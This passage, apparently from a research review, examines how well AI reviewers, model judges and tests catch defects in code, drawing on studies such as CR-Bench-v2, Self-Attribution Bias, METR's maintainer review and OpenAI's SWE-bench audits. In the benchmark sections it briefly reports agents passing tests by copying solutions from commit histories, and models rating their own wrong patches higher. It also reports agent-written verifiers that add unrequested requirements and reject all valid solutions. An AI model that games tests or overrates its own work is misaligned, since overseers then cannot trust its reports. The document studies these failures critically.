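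Outside researchers can avoid part of this problem by using defects found in some other way. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, traced bugs that users had reported in open-source Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then asked AI reviewers to examine those pull requests. Each of the 174 cases in their main test is a real bug that a project had merged.

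The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8%, even though the evaluators judged 78% of its comments useful. Users can like a tool that misses most of the serious bugs, which is a reason for caution about the positive reactions OpenAI reports. The systems did somewhat better when they criticised and revised their own reviews.

The score of a third may underestimate what the best reviewers can do. Pereira and colleagues tested simple set-ups, one of which gave a model the changed lines in a single call, and the strongest model was GPT-5.2. Reviewers also got no credit towards this score for reporting a different real bug in the same pull request. But a model had first removed bugs it classified as impossible to infer from the code, which should have made the test easier.

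In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 265 vulnerabilities, with access to the full repository. Nearly all the tests used the original code changes that had introduced the vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A model's report counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities.

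In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. A developer who investigates such a report might happen to find the real vulnerability, or might correctly dismiss the explanation and move on. Using all eight models together helped less than you would expect from their separate scores. The top four each found about three quarters of the 265 vulnerabilities. If their misses had been independent, those four together would have missed only about one, but all eight together missed 23.

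Yang and colleagues also tried two tools built for security review. OpenAI's tool lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points compared with the same model in its ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's tool raised recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more findings to review. The benchmark can't measure precision properly, since a finding that doesn't match the known vulnerability may still be real.

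The study outside OpenAI that most closely resembles its budget experiment is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). In it, three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run their own tests.

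Opus 5.5, the strongest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high. At each level it rejected only two of the 35 correct changes. The average review cost 4 cents at low effort, 9 cents at medium and 12 cents at high. Almost all of Opus 5.5's improvement came between low and medium effort, whereas the two smaller models improved most between medium and high. If one in six incoming changes were wrong, a reviewer as good as Opus 5.5 at high effort would raise the share of correct changes from 83% of those submitted to 91% of those accepted.

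| | Defective code | What counted as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 merged Python bugs | A comment identifies the known bug | about 33% |
| Yang and colleagues | 265 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Rust | A finding explains the cause | 78% |
| Shen and colleagues | 55 wrong changes to Django | The reviewer rejects the change | 55% |

These results differ because of the models and set-ups as well as the defects. Shen and colleagues' changes were probably harder than average, because the benchmark's tests had already removed the more obvious mistakes. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked, so it may have been reasonable to accept some of them. Without those 32, the sample was too small to confirm that more effort helped. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose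 product uses this kind of review.

When tests use old public code, a model may also have seen the fix in training, which could inflate its score. Given only the description of an issue, Opus 5.5 reproduced about two thirds of the lines in the official fix that weren't in the description. However, it accepted 71% of the wrong changes when its reviews appeared to rely on memory of the fix, compared with 46% otherwise. Shen and colleagues caution that the cases where it appeared to rely on memory may have been harder.

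*From Static to Dynamic (2026)* tests review over several rounds of discussion and revision, and finds consistently low recall for two existing approaches. *SWE-PRBench (2026)* compares models' reviews of 350 pull requests with human reviewers' comments. This measures agreement with people, so it can't reveal defects that both the models and the reviewers missed.

### Bugs that depend on a rule outside the code

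Some code is wrong only because it breaks a convention that appears nowhere in the code. Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on such bugs in three small experiments, each with five Python functions and one planted bug per function. The first experiment used textbook mistakes, such as stopping a loop one step early. Claude found every bug in all five of its attempts.

The second experiment used conventions from fields such as insurance and finance. At first, the documentation for each function stated the convention, so Claude only had to compare the code with it. After Zietsman removed those hints, Claude still found three of the five bugs every time, apparently because the code contained other clues. It found a fourth in four out of five attempts. It never found the fifth, where the code used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known dates. In all five attempts, it raised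 a concern about sorting instead and declared the implementation correct.

The third experiment used four reviewing tools from different companies. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this in all five attempts, and the other three tools never did. Claude repeatedly asserted that the swapped values were the official rule. Another function broke the medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the principal diagnosis. None of the tools caught this in their 20 attempts.

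The samples are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the hypothesis, so the results, which he describes as directional, can't establish how common such failures are. The results still show that finding a flaw can take the same knowledge as writing correct code, since an author who knew the fuel rule would have used the right numbers. Confirming the flaw is still easy if a critic cites the rule and the reader can look it up. Many companies have internal rules that aren't in any model's training data, and a critic can't cite those unless someone supplies them.

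### Whether people can judge the criticism

Critique-based oversight works best if people can easily tell good criticism from bad, and Leike and Christiano both expect that people usually can. Contractors removed some of CriticGPT's invented bugs, which supports this view, as does the nearly constant share of valid criticisms in the summary experiment.

Other results, though, suggest that judging criticism isn't trivial. Saunders and colleagues found that people comparing two critiques agreed with one another about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. McAleese and colleagues found that raters had low agreement about critiques of code unless they already knew of a specific bug. When Pereira and colleagues asked three expert developers to classify 60 AI review comments, the agreement between pairs of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.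 People may still be able to tell whether a bug is real even when they disagree about which comment is more useful.

Trębacz said in the talk that even very experienced engineers found it hard to assess comments on code they weren't responsible for. Even with her own code, she had several times thought a comment was wrong and realised only after an hour of investigation that it was right. A reader who gives up after ten minutes will therefore reject some correct comments, so the share of defects that the critic's comments identify (its recall) will be higher than the share that get fixed.

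A critic can also be right that code is broken but wrong about why. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programming problems that came with a proposed solution and an argument about whether the solution was correct. Human experts and models had to say what was wrong with the argument. On flawed arguments in general, the best model's explanation matched the reference explanation 77% of the time, and the experts' matched 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, these figures fell to 40% and 26%.

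Some of this reflects disagreement among the experts about how to describe an error, and another model judged whether two explanations matched. But Recchia and colleagues also examined the failures and found that people and models alike often overlooked subtle errors in arguments for the correct verdict. Running the program wouldn't necessarily help, because a failed run can confirm that the program is defective without confirming the critic's explanation. Similarly, most of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded were reports that identified the right file but misdescribed the flaw. A developer who accepts such a report may repair something harmless and leave the vulnerability in place.

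## The same model as author and as judge

Most experiments with model critics can't show whether checking work is easier than producing it, because a strong critic may catch a weaker model's bugs simply by being the better programmer. In a cleaner test, one model solves a set of problems and then judges solutions to the same problems, and researchers compare its performance on the two tasks.

### Measuring the gap

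Raw scores for solving and judging are hard to compare because a model that guesses will almost never solve a hard programming problem but can judge about half of all solutions correctly. Researchers therefore often measure judging by how much it improves a model's final answers.

In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model writes many answers to each question and scores them. The paper defines the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that remain after the researchers discard those with low scores, minus the accuracy of all the answers.

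Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a similar measure, verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. If $a$ is the solver's accuracy, $T$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and $F$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a.$$

Suppose a solver is right 30% of the time, and its verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 1000 answers, the verifier accepts 285 of the 300 right ones and 140 of the 700 wrong ones. About 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 37 points over the solver alone. If the same verifier checks 1000 answers from a solver that is right 90% of the time, it accepts 855 right answers and 20 wrong ones. About 98% of the accepted answers are then right, a gain of only about 8 points.

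The verifier is equally good in both cases, but the second solver could improve by only ten points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the maximum possible improvement. A simple version of it gives 53% for the first solver and 77% for the second. So whether checking helps strong solvers less can depend on which measure you use.

A verifier's accuracy can be more misleading than either measure. A verifier that accepted everything from the second solver would have an accuracy of 90% but a gain of zero. The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones.

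The two measures also differ because Song and colleagues compare answers to the same question, while Lu and colleagues pool answers to all questions. Suppose the first solver always succeeds on 30% of the questions and always fails on the rest. Verifier gain can still be 37 points if the accepted answers come mostly from questions the model can solve. But Song's gap is zero, since the answers to any one question are all right or all wrong. A positive verifier gain can therefore mean that a model can spot a bad answer, or just that it can tell when a question is too hard for it.

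Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers and found that it tracked real improvements. The solver kept answering until the verifier accepted an answer or it reached a limit on attempts. Verifier gain tracked the improvements much more closely with a limit of ten attempts than with three.

### What models gain from checking themselves

Song and colleagues tested models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, although they got some of the problems right. The relative gain from judging grew with the computation used to train the model, at least for some ways of asking it to judge. When models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, every model gave 10 most often.

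The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, but even its gap was below one point. Recognising the right answer to a trivia question seems to require knowing the same fact as giving it.

A check that is easy in theory can still be too hard for a particular model. Complexity theory suggests that models should gain a lot from checking their own sudoku solutions, but most of the models Song and colleagues tested gained nothing. The puzzles were 4×4, so a checker had to look at only twelve groups of four cells. The Qwen-2 model with 7 billion parameters solved 2% of the puzzles and did no better with checking. The version with 72 billion parameters improved from 9% to about 26%.

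Lu and colleagues extended this work to nine benchmarks and 37 models, including some with further training in reasoning. The models judged their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, such as Llama 3, and solutions from other families. They gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking those of their own family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers were more accurate judges overall, but they gained no more from checking their own solutions and accepted more of the wrong answers that they or other models in their family had written.

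Lu and colleagues also measured how similar different models' solutions were in wording. The more a solver's answers resembled the verifier's own, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers.

A model can approve its own mistakes without favouring its own work. If a false assumption caused the mistake, the model will probably rely on the same assumption when it checks the answer. In Zietsman's aviation example, Claude insisted that the swapped fuel reserves were the official rule. If it had written that function, it might well have made the same swap and then approved it.

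The gains were larger for mathematics, sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions that depend on knowledge. They were small for matrix multiplication, and Lu and colleagues say this is because there is no shortcut for checking the product. Freivalds' random test is a shortcut, but it doesn't help much with the 4×4 matrices in their benchmark. One round takes 48 multiplications and can miss half of the errors, while computing the whole product takes only 64.

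None of the nine benchmarks is a coding task. Logic was relatively easy to check and knowledge was not, and code requires both logic and knowledge of libraries and conventions, so these results don't show whether code should be relatively easy to check.

### Why a second check adds less to a reasoning model

Self-checking gave almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest model families that Lu and colleagues tested. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the relative gap grows with training. The researchers suggest that these models already check themselves while solving. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

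The earlier example shows how this could remove the gain. Suppose a model's first draft has a 30% chance of being right on each question. The model checks each draft as before, accepting 95% of right ones and 20% of wrong ones, and starts again whenever it rejects one. Its final answers are right 67% of the time. If it then judges those answers again and repeats its earlier judgements, it accepts all of them and the measured gain is zero. If the new judgements were independent, about 91% of the accepted answers would be right. A real second check is probably somewhere in between, since it may turn up something new but relies on the same knowledge.

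A reasoning model may already have used its ability to check while reaching its answer, so a small measured gap is weak evidence that checking is useless or hard. For the same reason, asking the model to review its finished work may add little protection.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. Counting phrases doesn't show that the checks found anything, and the four families differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to stop one model from checking itself while solving and measure whether the second pass becomes more useful.

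### The same test on programs

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested two fairly small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each one was correct, without reasoning first. Programs counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's tests.

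Campos and colleagues don't report verifier gain, but it can be calculated from the rates they publish. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries.

| | Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss, BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that are correct | 55.3% | 40.2% | 80.4% | 45.8% |
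| Correct programs accepted | 80% | 82% | 50% | 55% |
| Wrong programs accepted | 31% | 65% | 24% | 32% |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 76.0% | 45.8% | 89.4% | 59.4% |
| Verifier gain, in points | 20.7 | 5.6 | 9.0 | 13.6 |

All four gains are positive, so the models' judgements carry some information about which of their programs work. But none are accurate enough to certify code. Qwen3-Coder accepted about two thirds of its wrong programs on the practical tasks, and gpt-oss rejected half of its correct contest solutions.

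Some of the gain probably comes from recognising hard problems rather than finding bugs. In a related test, Campos and colleagues ranked Qwen3-Coder's programs by the probability it gave to "Yes". Across all pairs of one passing and one failing program, the passing one ranked higher about 76% of the time. This fell to about 63% when both programs were attempts at the same problem (chance is 50%). The researchers could also predict whether Qwen3-Coder's code would work from its internal state before it wrote any code, about as well as from its state when judging the finished program.

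Reasoning raised gpt-oss's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on wrong programs) from 62.4% to 67.8% on a sample of 498 programs. It used a median of about 1,100 tokens per program. These models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may not see gains of the same size.

Models have an easier job when they only have to rank answers. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to programming tasks. One answer in each pair was correct, and the models had to pick it without running anything. Reasoning models did best, and comparing two answers worked better than scoring each separately, but swapping the order of the answers could change a model's accuracy substantially. Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly perfect on a similar older benchmark but did much worse on *CodeJudgeBench*, where stronger models had written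 the answers and their errors were often subtle. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they paired different models. The gap shrank as the generator improved and the verifier stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues told general-purpose judges to write their own reference answer before comparing the two candidates. A high score here shows that the judge can pick the right program, but not that judging was less work than programming, since the judge also wrote a program. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which surveys earlier studies, describes model judges of code as promising but fragile, and notes that their verdicts depend on the choice of model, the format of the task and the wording of the instructions.

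A model can also write a program to do the judging, but this is itself a programming task, and the model can get the specification wrong. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether agents can write such programs using only the information available for solving the task. In all 36 configurations, the resulting verifiers were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the false rejections analysed came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task, often because the agent had added an unjustified requirement. The agents missed this when testing their verifiers because they tried only solutions that met the extra requirement, or never checked that the verifier could accept anything.

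### Bias toward one's own work

Models may also judge work more kindly because they wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate how likely the patches were to be correct. In about 99% of comparisons, models rating patches in a new conversation scored one that passed the tests above one that failed. This fell to 92% when they rated a patch in a later turn of the conversation where they wrote it, and to 89% when they rated it in the same response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches.

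Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference. The bias appeared when the patch was part of the model's own earlier output, so asking for a review in a new conversation may avoid much of it. A tool that asks an agent to review its work at the end of a long session recreates the condition in which the bias appeared.

The 99% is much better than the results on LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, but it measures how well the ratings separate patches that pass the tests from those that fail. A patch can pass and still be wrong, as many did in Shen and colleagues' Django experiment, so the result doesn't mean that models can certify that their own patches are correct.

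Researchers disagree about whether models prefer their own answers when choosing between two. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews the dispute. On tasks with checkable answers, strong judges often prefer their own answers because those answers are right. A stricter statistical test confirmed only about half of the reported cases of self-preference. When 20 judges compared answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own and nine favoured the other model's.

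When a model judges code, a preference for a certain style can look like a preference for its own work. In an experiment in *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude chose between its own solution and another model's. When only one included documentation, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, but it also did so 76% of the time when neither solution was its own. After the researchers removed such style differences, no single model showed a significant preference for its own code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a similar result for four models that revised text to meet checkable instructions.

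Shared mistakes therefore look like a bigger problem for code review than a model's bias towards its own code. Hiding the author's identity or standardising the style doesn't help a reviewer catch a mistake that it shares with the author. A reviewer from another model family is more likely to help, although the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested still missed many of the same vulnerabilities.

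### Producing without judging, and judging without producing

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) argues that models can learn to produce expert-like work without the understanding a person would need to do so. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. In one summarisation task, GPT-4 always chose correctly when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

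This doesn't mean that judging was harder than producing for the models. The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as the model should be better at judging than the model is. The tasks also gave the models more freedom when writing, because they could write any acceptable continuation of a conversation but had to choose the one the researchers had marked as correct. GPT-4 is now very old, and none of the datasets involved code.

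The opposite can happen too. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to verify without learning to generate. They study a verifier that scores an answer by how much training has changed the model's probability of writing it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability of writing answer $y$ to question $x$ before training, $\pi$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ is a constant. Such a model can learn to score every right answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one without becoming more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as likely to write a right answer. If that factor is ten and the original chance of writing a right answer was one in a billion, the trained model can judge perfectly and still have only a one-in-a-hundred-million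 chance of writing one.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Finding one is NP-complete, but checking one only requires following the route. They trained a small language model on pairs of proposed routes, one valid and one invalid. On new networks it picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, but it could not produce any valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

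This is strong evidence against the idea that a verifier must be able to do the work it judges. But finding a Hamiltonian cycle, like solving a sudoku, is a favourable case because a quick check settles whether an answer is right. The experiment also tested only ranking. It doesn't show that a model could learn to certify programs it couldn't write when no quick check exists.

Models may learn to judge facts before they learn to produce them, even though Song and colleagues found almost no gap for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure, and most closed this gap with more training. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to recognise the cure more slowly than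 the ability to name it. The two results may be compatible, because Song and colleagues measured whether judging improved a model's own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mainly measured how well models judged answers proposed by others.

Davidson and colleagues then replaced some of the facts with new versions. The models learned to give the new answers but still accepted the old ones. If the same thing happens with software libraries, a model could write correct code for the current version of a library and still approve someone else's code that relies on behaviour the library no longer has.

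## Tests and execution as a check

Reviewers and model judges mostly judge code by reading it, whereas a test runs the code and compares the result with an expected answer. Tests are the strongest case for the premise that checking is easier than producing. Running a program usually takes seconds and requires no understanding of how it works, and a persuasive comment in the code can't change the result. Basili and Selby's testers often overlooked wrong outputs, which an automated test prevents by comparing the output with one that somebody wrote down in advance.

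### What a passed test establishes

A passed test establishes that the program gave the expected output on the chosen input. For example, suppose a company wants a function that tells whether two bookings for a meeting room overlap, and a model writes this:

```python
def overlap(a_start, a_end, b_start, b_end):
    return a_start <= b_start < a_end or a_start < b_end <= a_end
```

The function returns `True` if the second booking starts or ends during the first. A careful tester might try these six cases:

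| First booking | Second booking | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–11 | 10–12 | overlap | overlap |
| 10–12 | 9–11 | overlap | overlap |
| 9–12 | 10–11 | overlap | overlap |
| 9–10 | 9–10 | overlap | overlap |
| 9–10 | 11–12 | no overlap | no overlap |
| 9–10 | 10–11 | no overlap | no overlap |

The function passes all six tests, which exercise both halves of its condition. But if the first booking is 10–11 and the second is 9–12, the second neither starts nor ends during the first, so the function returns `False` and the company books the room twice. The tester tried one booking inside another, but only with the longer one first.

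If bookings start and end on the hour between 9:00 and 17:00, there are 36 possible bookings and 1,296 pairs. The function is wrong on 126 of those pairs, or about 10%. A computer can test all 1,296 instantly, but the test will reveal the bug only if the tester has some way of knowing the right answers.

### Where the right answers come from

A test oracle is a way to determine the correct output for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys the possible sources. A formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or a second program that does the same job can serve as an oracle. Checking for crashes works for almost any software, since a crash is nearly always wrong. When no oracle is available, a person has to decide what the output should be. Generating inputs is easy, so the lack of an oracle often limits how much anyone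 can test.

For the booking function, a second program could list the hours each booking covers and check whether any hour is on both lists. This program would be slower but hard to get wrong, and comparing the two programs on every pair of bookings would expose all 126 errors. However, the tester would have written the function again in a simpler form.

The tester could also check that the order of the bookings doesn't matter. The function returns `False` for 10–11 and 9–12 but `True` for 9–12 and 10–11, so at least one answer must be wrong. Swapping the bookings exposes the bug in all 126 cases, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer to any of them. Testers call this kind of rule a metamorphic relation. It is an easy way to find some flaws, but passing the check doesn't show that the function is correct, because a function that always returned `True` would also pass.

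None of these methods settles whether a meeting that ends at 10:00 conflicts with one that starts at 10:00. The sixth test assumes it doesn't, but the company may want time to clean the room. If so, the test is wrong, and a function that did what the company wanted would fail it.

### Porting Bun with the old program as oracle

Testing is most useful when a trusted program already does the job. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an unusually large example. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, was about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. In May 2026, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude rewrote it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

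Bun's tests are in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same suite could check both the old and new versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained about 60,000 tests, which made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. When the two versions behaved differently, the old one was normally right by definition. This removed most of the oracle problem (how to decide what behavior is correct), because Bun's developers had already spent years deciding what Bun should do.

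Before merging, the team ran the whole test suite on six platforms until everything passed. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running and tried some commands by hand. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work and were told to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the old and checked whether the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. Much of the remaining checking took place between the merge and the first official release, including 11 rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

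Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke because of it. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the code added a file to a list inside an `assert` statement. Zig always ran that statement, but Rust leaves out the equivalent one when it builds the version for users, so the file was missing from the list in that version but not in developers' own builds. In another, the old program ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files and the new one crashed.

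In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anyone should trust the test suite to catch mistakes in a million lines of new code when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. Kelley leads the development of Zig, so he isn't a neutral party.

Sumner's figures support part of this objection. He reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release, which had been through the same kind of testing. Passing the suite is therefore weak evidence that Bun has no serious defects. But it is much better evidence that the new version does what the old one did, which was the purpose of the port. The old program was an imperfect reference even for this purpose, since the port copied at least one indexing mistake from it.

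The port is already in wide use. Sumner writes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files, which supports the claim that it ships the port. Uneventful use, like a flat revert rate, mainly rules out obvious breakage. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that wrote the port.

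Checking was cheap for this project partly because developers had already spent years writing Bun and its tests. The $165,000 doesn't include that work. A team that asks an agent for a new product has no existing program or tests to start from.

### Tests that reject correct work

Developers of AI models rely on tests to measure progress. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the most popular coding benchmarks, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives the description of a real issue and the code from before the fix. Its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests from the original repair.

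OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a tool read the type information in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for unrequested behaviour. For example, the original fix to one mathematical function resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the model was given the description of only one.

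The audit covered problems that models often failed, so 59.4% isn't an error rate for the whole benchmark. The faulty problems still make up about 16% of the 500. They remained even though this was a cleaned-up version of an earlier benchmark, and three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems to remove this kind of fault. Judging whether a test is fair is itself a form of checking, and experts evidently find it difficult.

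Unfair tests can also reward models for remembering the official solution, even when they reject most other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

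OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of these to be broken. A separate review by five engineers per task found 249.

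This time the audit explicitly reported both tests that were too strict and tests that covered so little of the requested feature that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers named poor coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A missing test may be harder to notice than an unfair one. Agents also found ways to pass without solving the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

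### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Even fair tests cover only part of what a project wants from a change. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment that compared the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches from AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. They marked each patch as acceptable or needing changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

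Maintainers can be inconsistent or unusually demanding, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score on average. Roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

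Some of these patches were clear false acceptances because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were wrong to pass this second group only if the specification requires maintainable code. The maintainers cared about maintainability, but the benchmark's tests didn't check for it.

The models looked much more capable when judged by tests than when judged by maintainers. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the experiment, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. METR considers the exact values unreliable because most tasks in the benchmark are of similar length, but it is confident that the tests give much higher estimates.

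The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can normally respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. More recent models may do better. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they usually run.

METR's maintainers found few cases where tests rejected a valid patch. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's audit looked at problems that a model kept failing, where unfair tests are most likely, so its results don't necessarily conflict with METR's. A patch can also be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair.

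The experiment came close to measuring directly whether checking code is easier than writing it. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and estimated how long they would need to write a proper patch themselves. The ratio of review time to writing time would show how much work checking takes, relative to writing, for experts who know the code. METR's published results include neither number, so we can't calculate it. The ratio would also leave out part of the checking, because the reviewers had been told that the patches passed automated tests. A low ratio would need to be weighed against possible errors in the reviews, since the maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

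### Trying again until the tests pass

Tests take little compute to run, so a model can keep writing programs until one passes. If the tests were perfect, this would eventually solve every problem that the model had any chance of solving. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that imperfect tests limit what the model can achieve, however many programs it writes.

If attempts at a problem are independent, the chance that the first accepted program is right equals the share of accepted answers that are right, which is the first term in the formula for verifier gain. That share doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so trying more often makes it more likely that some program passes, but not that a passing program is right.

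For example, suppose a model has a 50% chance per attempt of solving each of 500 easy problems and a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of 500 hard ones. Attempts are independent, and the tests accept every correct program and 4% of incorrect ones.

| Maximum attempts | Problems with a right program accepted | Problems with a wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 30 |
| 5 | 491 | 108 |
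| 10 | 521 | 178 |
| 100 | 581 | 416 |
| No limit | 582 | 418 |

The model would solve all 1,000 problems with perfect tests and unlimited computing power, but with these tests it never solves more than 582, however much computing power it uses. A model that was right 60% of the time on its first attempt would do better without any tests, solving about 600.

Most of the easy problems have an accepted program within a few attempts. After that, nearly all the new acceptances are for hard problems, where each attempt is about four times as likely to produce a wrong program that passes as a right one that passes. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, it is best in this example to stop after five attempts. Stroebl and colleagues similarly found that the best number of attempts can be below ten under realistic assumptions. On two sets of short programming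 exercises, they also found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, so no amount of resampling would let those models match a sufficiently strong one.

Real attempts aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If the tests detect its usual mistake, the ceiling may be higher than the formula gives. But if they can't, as in the booking function, code with that mistake may pass on every attempt.

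A team can raise the limit by writing better tests, which requires someone to think of the missing cases. In the table, cutting false acceptance from 4% to 0.4% would raise the limit from 582 problems to about 856. A little work on the tests can therefore help more than a lot of extra sampling, but sampling is much easier to automate.

### What strict tests cost in training

Making tests stricter also has a drawback. Developers often have one model write problems, solutions and tests, and train another model on the solutions that pass. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of tests affects the trained model. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the amount of training data the same in each comparison.

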